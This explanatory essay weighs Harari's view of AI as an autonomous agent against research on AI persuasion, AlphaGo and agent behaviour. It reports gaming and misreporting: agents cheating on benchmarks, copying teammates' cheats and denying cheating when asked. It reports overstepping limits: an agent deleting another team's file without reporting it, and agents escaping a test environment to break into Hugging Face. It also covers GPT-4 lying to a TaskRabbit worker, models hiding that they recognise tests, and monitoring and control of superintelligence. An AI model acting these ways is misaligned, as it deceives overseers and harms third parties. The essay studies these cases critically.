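Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, measured whether people signed petitions after talking to an AI, because changing a survey answer commits nobody to anything. They recruited 14,779 British adults and used eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. Those who had a persuasive conversation with the AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one study, and 19.7 points in the other, than a control group that chatted with an AI about something neutral.

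The approaches that changed the most opinions did not collect the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions and the worst of eight ways to get signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The researchers compared only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation between the two effects. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

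Even if Reason's reviewer were entirely right that beliefs are stubborn, AI could still affect politics by getting people to act on the beliefs they have. None of these experiments shows that it has decided an election. The British researchers paid people to talk to the AI, whereas a voter at home can close the chat. Bots for Harris and bots for Trump both worked, so in a real campaign with both, their effects might largely cancel out. Voters would still be exposed to false claims from both sides.

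### Institutions as a brake

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect the pace of change outside the laboratory to depend more on what people and organizations do with AI than on the abilities of the models. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But in medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They treat this delay as a problem to work on, and ask how to make testing faster without making it less safe.

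Kapoor and colleagues reject two common positions. Many heads of AI companies think that superintelligence will overcome such obstacles. Some of the industry's fiercest critics agree, and therefore concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and insist that the technology must fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, as an example of the harm this second position can do.

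Harari doesn't fit fully into either group. His "alien intelligence" resembles the view of AI as something like a separate species, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticized in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. But his view of institutions is close to theirs. They regard institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and Harari wants new ones in which people and computers together check that algorithms are safe and fair. Kapoor and colleagues also say that alignment is only one of the defences society needs, and that resilience is the most neglected. Harari's standing institutions for unforeseen dangers are a form of resilience, and neither he nor they would rely solely on building an AI that never goes wrong.

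Kapoor and colleagues think slow adoption can give society time to shape the effects of AI, while Harari worries that people will meanwhile come to depend on AI too much to switch it off. Both could be right. For example, a bank that adopted AI cautiously over ten years would have time to test the software, but it might also end up with nobody who remembers how to decide on a loan without it. The time helps only if the bank uses some of it to preserve its ability to make those decisions without AI.

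Political persuasion has less of this friction. A campaign can put a chatbot online without reforming a hospital or waiting for a clinical trial, and it may not need a leading company's model. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues took a small, freely available model and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. The campaign's main remaining obstacle is getting voters to talk to the chatbot.

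## Is AI an agent and not a tool? The evidence from 2016 to 2026

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told each chatbot which side to argue, so the results are only weak evidence for or against Harari's larger claim that AI makes decisions by itself. That claim conflates three ideas. A system acts autonomously if it chooses its own steps towards a goal that somebody else set. It has goals of its own if it pursues something nobody asked for. It has escaped control if people who want to stop it can't. A system can escape control without meeting either of the other two conditions, as Goethe's broom does when the apprentice can't stop it. *Nexus* relies heavily on two examples, a board game and a puzzle on a website, and both are mainly evidence of autonomy.

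### A move in Seoul

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where strong players hardly ever play at that stage. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it proved to be excellent, and AlphaGo won the game.

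DeepMind's researchers had trained a neural network on about 30 million positions from human games to predict what a strong player would do, and then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. A second network estimated who was winning. During a game, AlphaGo used both networks to search through possible continuations and played the move the search selected. The researchers later found that the program had put the chance of a human playing move 37 at about one in 10,000, so it was not copying human players when it chose that move.

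Humans had supplied the rules, the training method and the aim of winning, and a DeepMind programmer placed the stones on the board. But no human chose the move, and nobody at DeepMind played well enough to have chosen it. By Harari's definitions, that makes AlphaGo an agent. More than 50 years earlier, Wiener's checkers program had beaten its programmers with a strategy they had not thought of, so it would qualify too, and AI's ability to decide by itself would long predate worries about chatbots.

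AlphaGo's makers gave it its only goal, winning, and it couldn't have chosen another. Its reasoning was alien at first, but professionals have since studied its games and borrowed from them. Even a system that is better than any human overall can be slow to detect its own mistakes. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, reported that in the game AlphaGo lost, it went wrong at move 79, but its estimate of its chances reflected the mistake only around move 87.

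### The worker and the CAPTCHA

The other example comes from the safety document that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, was testing whether an early version of the model could gather resources and copy itself. One obstacle was a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and the worker asked half-jokingly whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

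GPT-4 had a lot of human help in hiring somebody through TaskRabbit, according to ARC's fuller account, which the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell examined in June 2023. A researcher suggested the site and operated it for GPT-4, which couldn't browse the web. Many retellings instead give the impression that the model went online and hired somebody on its own initiative. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at the larger task of gathering resources and copying itself unaided.

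Even with these corrections, GPT-4 still lied, and nobody seems to have told it to lie, let alone which lie to tell. Harari makes this point in *Nexus*. He grants that the researchers set the goal but argues that the model had a good deal of freedom in how to reach it. A CAPTCHA is a trivial test, but the lie fits the pattern Soares described with his broom, in which a system gets around anything that blocks its goal. Here, an honest answer would have blocked it. Still, GPT-4 had no reason to solve a CAPTCHA until a researcher gave it one, and the scheme would have ended if the researcher had stopped passing on its messages.

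### "Idiots" in offices

Harari told Gardels in September 2024 that these systems "are idiots," meaning that each was extremely capable but only in one narrow field. AlphaGo could not bake a cookie, and a military AI that could identify a Hamas headquarters could not build a weapon. He still expected them to become powerful, like his tax lawyer, because people were installing them in banks, armies and hospitals.

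This description suited AlphaGo much better than the chatbots of 2024, which could already write computer code, legal letters and cookie recipes. But Harari's argument about bureaucracy doesn't depend on how many things an AI can do. A narrow program that refuses loans has power over applicants because the bank has given it that job.

Gardels was reminded of Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official whose trial led Hannah Arendt to write of the "banality of evil". In the philosopher Judith Butler's reading, Arendt thought Eichmann had carried out policy without intentions in the usual sense, because he never reflected on what he was doing. Gardels thought this described AI bureaucrats exactly. On this view, a machine could do great harm without any goals of its own.

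Harari was pessimistic about off switches because he feared that people would lose control by becoming dependent on AI, not because machines might resist. That could happen even with software that obeys every command. He told Gardels that if an unauthorized agent tried to launch nuclear missiles, people could shut it down.

Harari expected AI to advance. He compared ChatGPT to an amoeba and guessed that the AI equivalent of a *Tyrannosaurus rex* might arrive by 2040 or 2050.

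### Agents that cheat

AI companies now use "agent" more specifically than Harari does. They mean a language model that receives a task, uses tools such as a web browser or a command line, reads the results and decides what to do next, often for many steps without asking anyone. These agents no longer need a person to relay their messages, as a researcher did between GPT-4 and TaskRabbit. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes agents that work together as pervasive in fields from scientific research to finance.

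More autonomy gives an agent more ways to do a job badly while appearing to do it well. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a test of how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. It defines cheating as taking a shortcut that satisfies the scoring without doing the job properly. An agent might tamper with the scorer, reach the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or cross a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

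OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agent with the shared store behaved much like Goethe's broom, except that it also chose its method. It had no goal beyond its instructions, which didn't mention the other team.

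Tests like this may understate the problem if models recognize them as tests. The results also depend on the kind of task. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that five leading models all cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute gave them cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating also spreads between agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six models. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. On new problems, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of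 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This counts against Harari's hope that institutions can find and repair errors, because a reviewer caught the error and the other agents still repeated it. It gives only limited support to his picture of machines that decide for themselves. An agent that rarely cheats alone but nearly always cheats after a teammate gets away with it is acting autonomously, but it takes its standards from whatever it has just read. An organisation could use that tendency. For example, if rejected cheats spread through the shared record, it could try removing them instead of marking them as wrong.

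### Getting out

Some agents have done more than spoil a task. InternetUA reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The following month, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker described a UK safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorized actions online.

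The Hugging Face break-in is the clearest case of escape from control, and it required strikingly little private ambition. The agents were trying to do well on a test that people had set them. They left the environment that was supposed to contain them and harmed a company that had nothing to do with the test. But they did not put themselves beyond anyone's power to shut them down for good, which is what Harari means by losing the planet to AI.

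Evidence that AI systems have goals of their own is harder to interpret. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Training can evidently produce tendencies that nobody chose. Whether to call such a tendency a goal is partly a matter of taste. The case for doing so is that the tendency is general, persists when the task changes, and is unwanted by the model's developers. But a model may misbehave out of habit without pursuing any particular outcome.

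### Reading an alien mind

Harari thinks of AI as alien, so he infers that people won't be able to understand its decisions. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network, are trying to prove this inference wrong and have had mixed results.

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain completely how its models work by breaking them into understandable parts. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the team now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that real incidents need investigating, including attacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that reading a model's written reasoning, which exposed GPT-4 planning its excuse, may become less effective. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at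 solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Developers can also look at a model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent its internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the original, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the method and found cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. They confirmed these cases with other methods. The training does not directly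 reward true or even readable descriptions, so a plausible description still needs checking.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had similarly moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems, as Smith and colleagues described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Cammarata has not given up on the larger ambition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the research company Goodfire, he argues that the field misread its early evidence. Some neurons in an older image-recognition network seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata blames much of the confusion on flaws in that network's design. After making ordinary improvements, without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99% to 100% of the neurons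 in its last layer easy to interpret. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with trillions of parameters.

Even if he is right, knowing what each neuron responds to would not by itself explain why an agent deleted another team's file. But people may not need a full explanation to control an agent. A monitor that reliably detected when a model was about to hide something would give operators the timely warning that Wiener wanted, even if they didn't understand most of the model. So Harari is right that people don't fully understand these systems, but a system can be alien and still be readable.

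### From bureaucrats to superintelligence

Harari still distinguishes tools from agents the way he did in 2024. In July 2026 he told El País that a knife cannot decide whether to murder someone or cut salad, while a drone with AI could decide which building to crash into. He again cited AlphaGo, this time for inventing a new way to play, and added that an AI weapon might invent another weapon.

His emphasis has changed more than his definitions. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), a conversation held in London on 5 October, his earlier talk of idiots who can't bake a cookie has mostly gone. He said AI might become more intelligent and more powerful than people, and that after a few wrong decisions the world could be in the hands of something else "within a very short time". Asked how long people have to act, he said nobody has any idea, a vaguer but much more urgent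 answer than his old guess of 2040 or 2050. He called the race to superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task, unsafe and "almost religious". In November he discussed a future of vastly greater intelligence with Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, in The Humanist Review's *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026).

At the London event Harari rejected a general halt to AI because it can do a lot of good in medicine and transport, and he recommended using existing systems for such purposes. This advice is easier to act on than the rule against summoning powers you cannot control, but it implies that being an agent is not in itself the problem. If people can safely use today's AI in hospitals, what matters is how capable the agent is and how well people can check it. In 2024 he told Gardels that anyone who expected built-in safety mechanisms and regulations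 to be enough had misunderstood what an agent is, yet using existing AI well would require quite a lot of both.

On superintelligence, Harari said in London that "there is no example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one." Chickens don't control humans, and he expects the gap between humans and AI to be at least as big as the gap between chickens and humans.

Harari himself gave an apparent counterexample in the 2024 interview when he described physicists who take orders from ideologues. He could reply that the ideologues were more intelligent about people. But then intelligence is several different abilities, and the rule could become true by definition, because whoever ends up in charge would count as more intelligent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who shares many of Harari's fears, has pointed out another exception, which is that a baby has considerable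 control over its mother. This happens because evolution made mothers care about babies, so the example is reassuring only if developers can make AI care in a similar way.

The comparison with chickens is weak for a different reason. Chickens did not build humans, choose how to train them or test them before release. People do all of this with AI, and they can run thousands of copies of a system to see what it does. No weaker species has ever designed a stronger one, so history has no examples of this succeeding or failing. Harari can fairly say that the designers are not doing very well so far. They cannot yet stop agents from cheating on routine work, and it would be odd to expect perfect obedience from much more capable ones. That is a good reason not to race to build them, even without a law of nature that the weaker can never control the stronger.

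### Who answers for an agent

Some critics object to the word "agent" because it hides the people and companies who build and deploy a system. A small Canadian case illustrates their concern. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. When he took the airline to a tribunal, Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him.

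Ball raises the same objection about Myanmar, where far more was at stake, arguing that Facebook's managers could have changed the algorithm and chose not to. The comparison with Eichmann shows the difficulty. A court could try him, but nobody can try a loan program, so the blame has to fall on the bank or the developer if it is to fall on anyone.

Harari has also criticized the technology companies recently. Mladina's *Ko se ločita kapitalizem in človeštvo* (2026), an interview in a Slovenian weekly, introduces him as explaining why people should fear American technology companies more than killer robots. According to the headline of Abe (2026), *A las grandes tecnológicas la compasión, la empatía o la democracia*, he says that compassion, empathy and democracy are irrelevant to such companies. This is consistent with calling AI an agent, because in law an agent acts on behalf of someone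 else, who is often liable for what the agent does. For example, an employer can't escape a claim by pointing out that the driver chose the route.

The Gray Swan results support the critics on one point. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, another Gemini 4 model in 18.6%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Such large differences between one company's models make cheating look much less like a general trait of agents and more like a result of how developers train models and which ones customers pick. Responsibility will be harder to assign when agents from several companies share their work. If one agent finds a cheat and forty others copy it, the agent that does the damage may belong to a different company from the one that started it.
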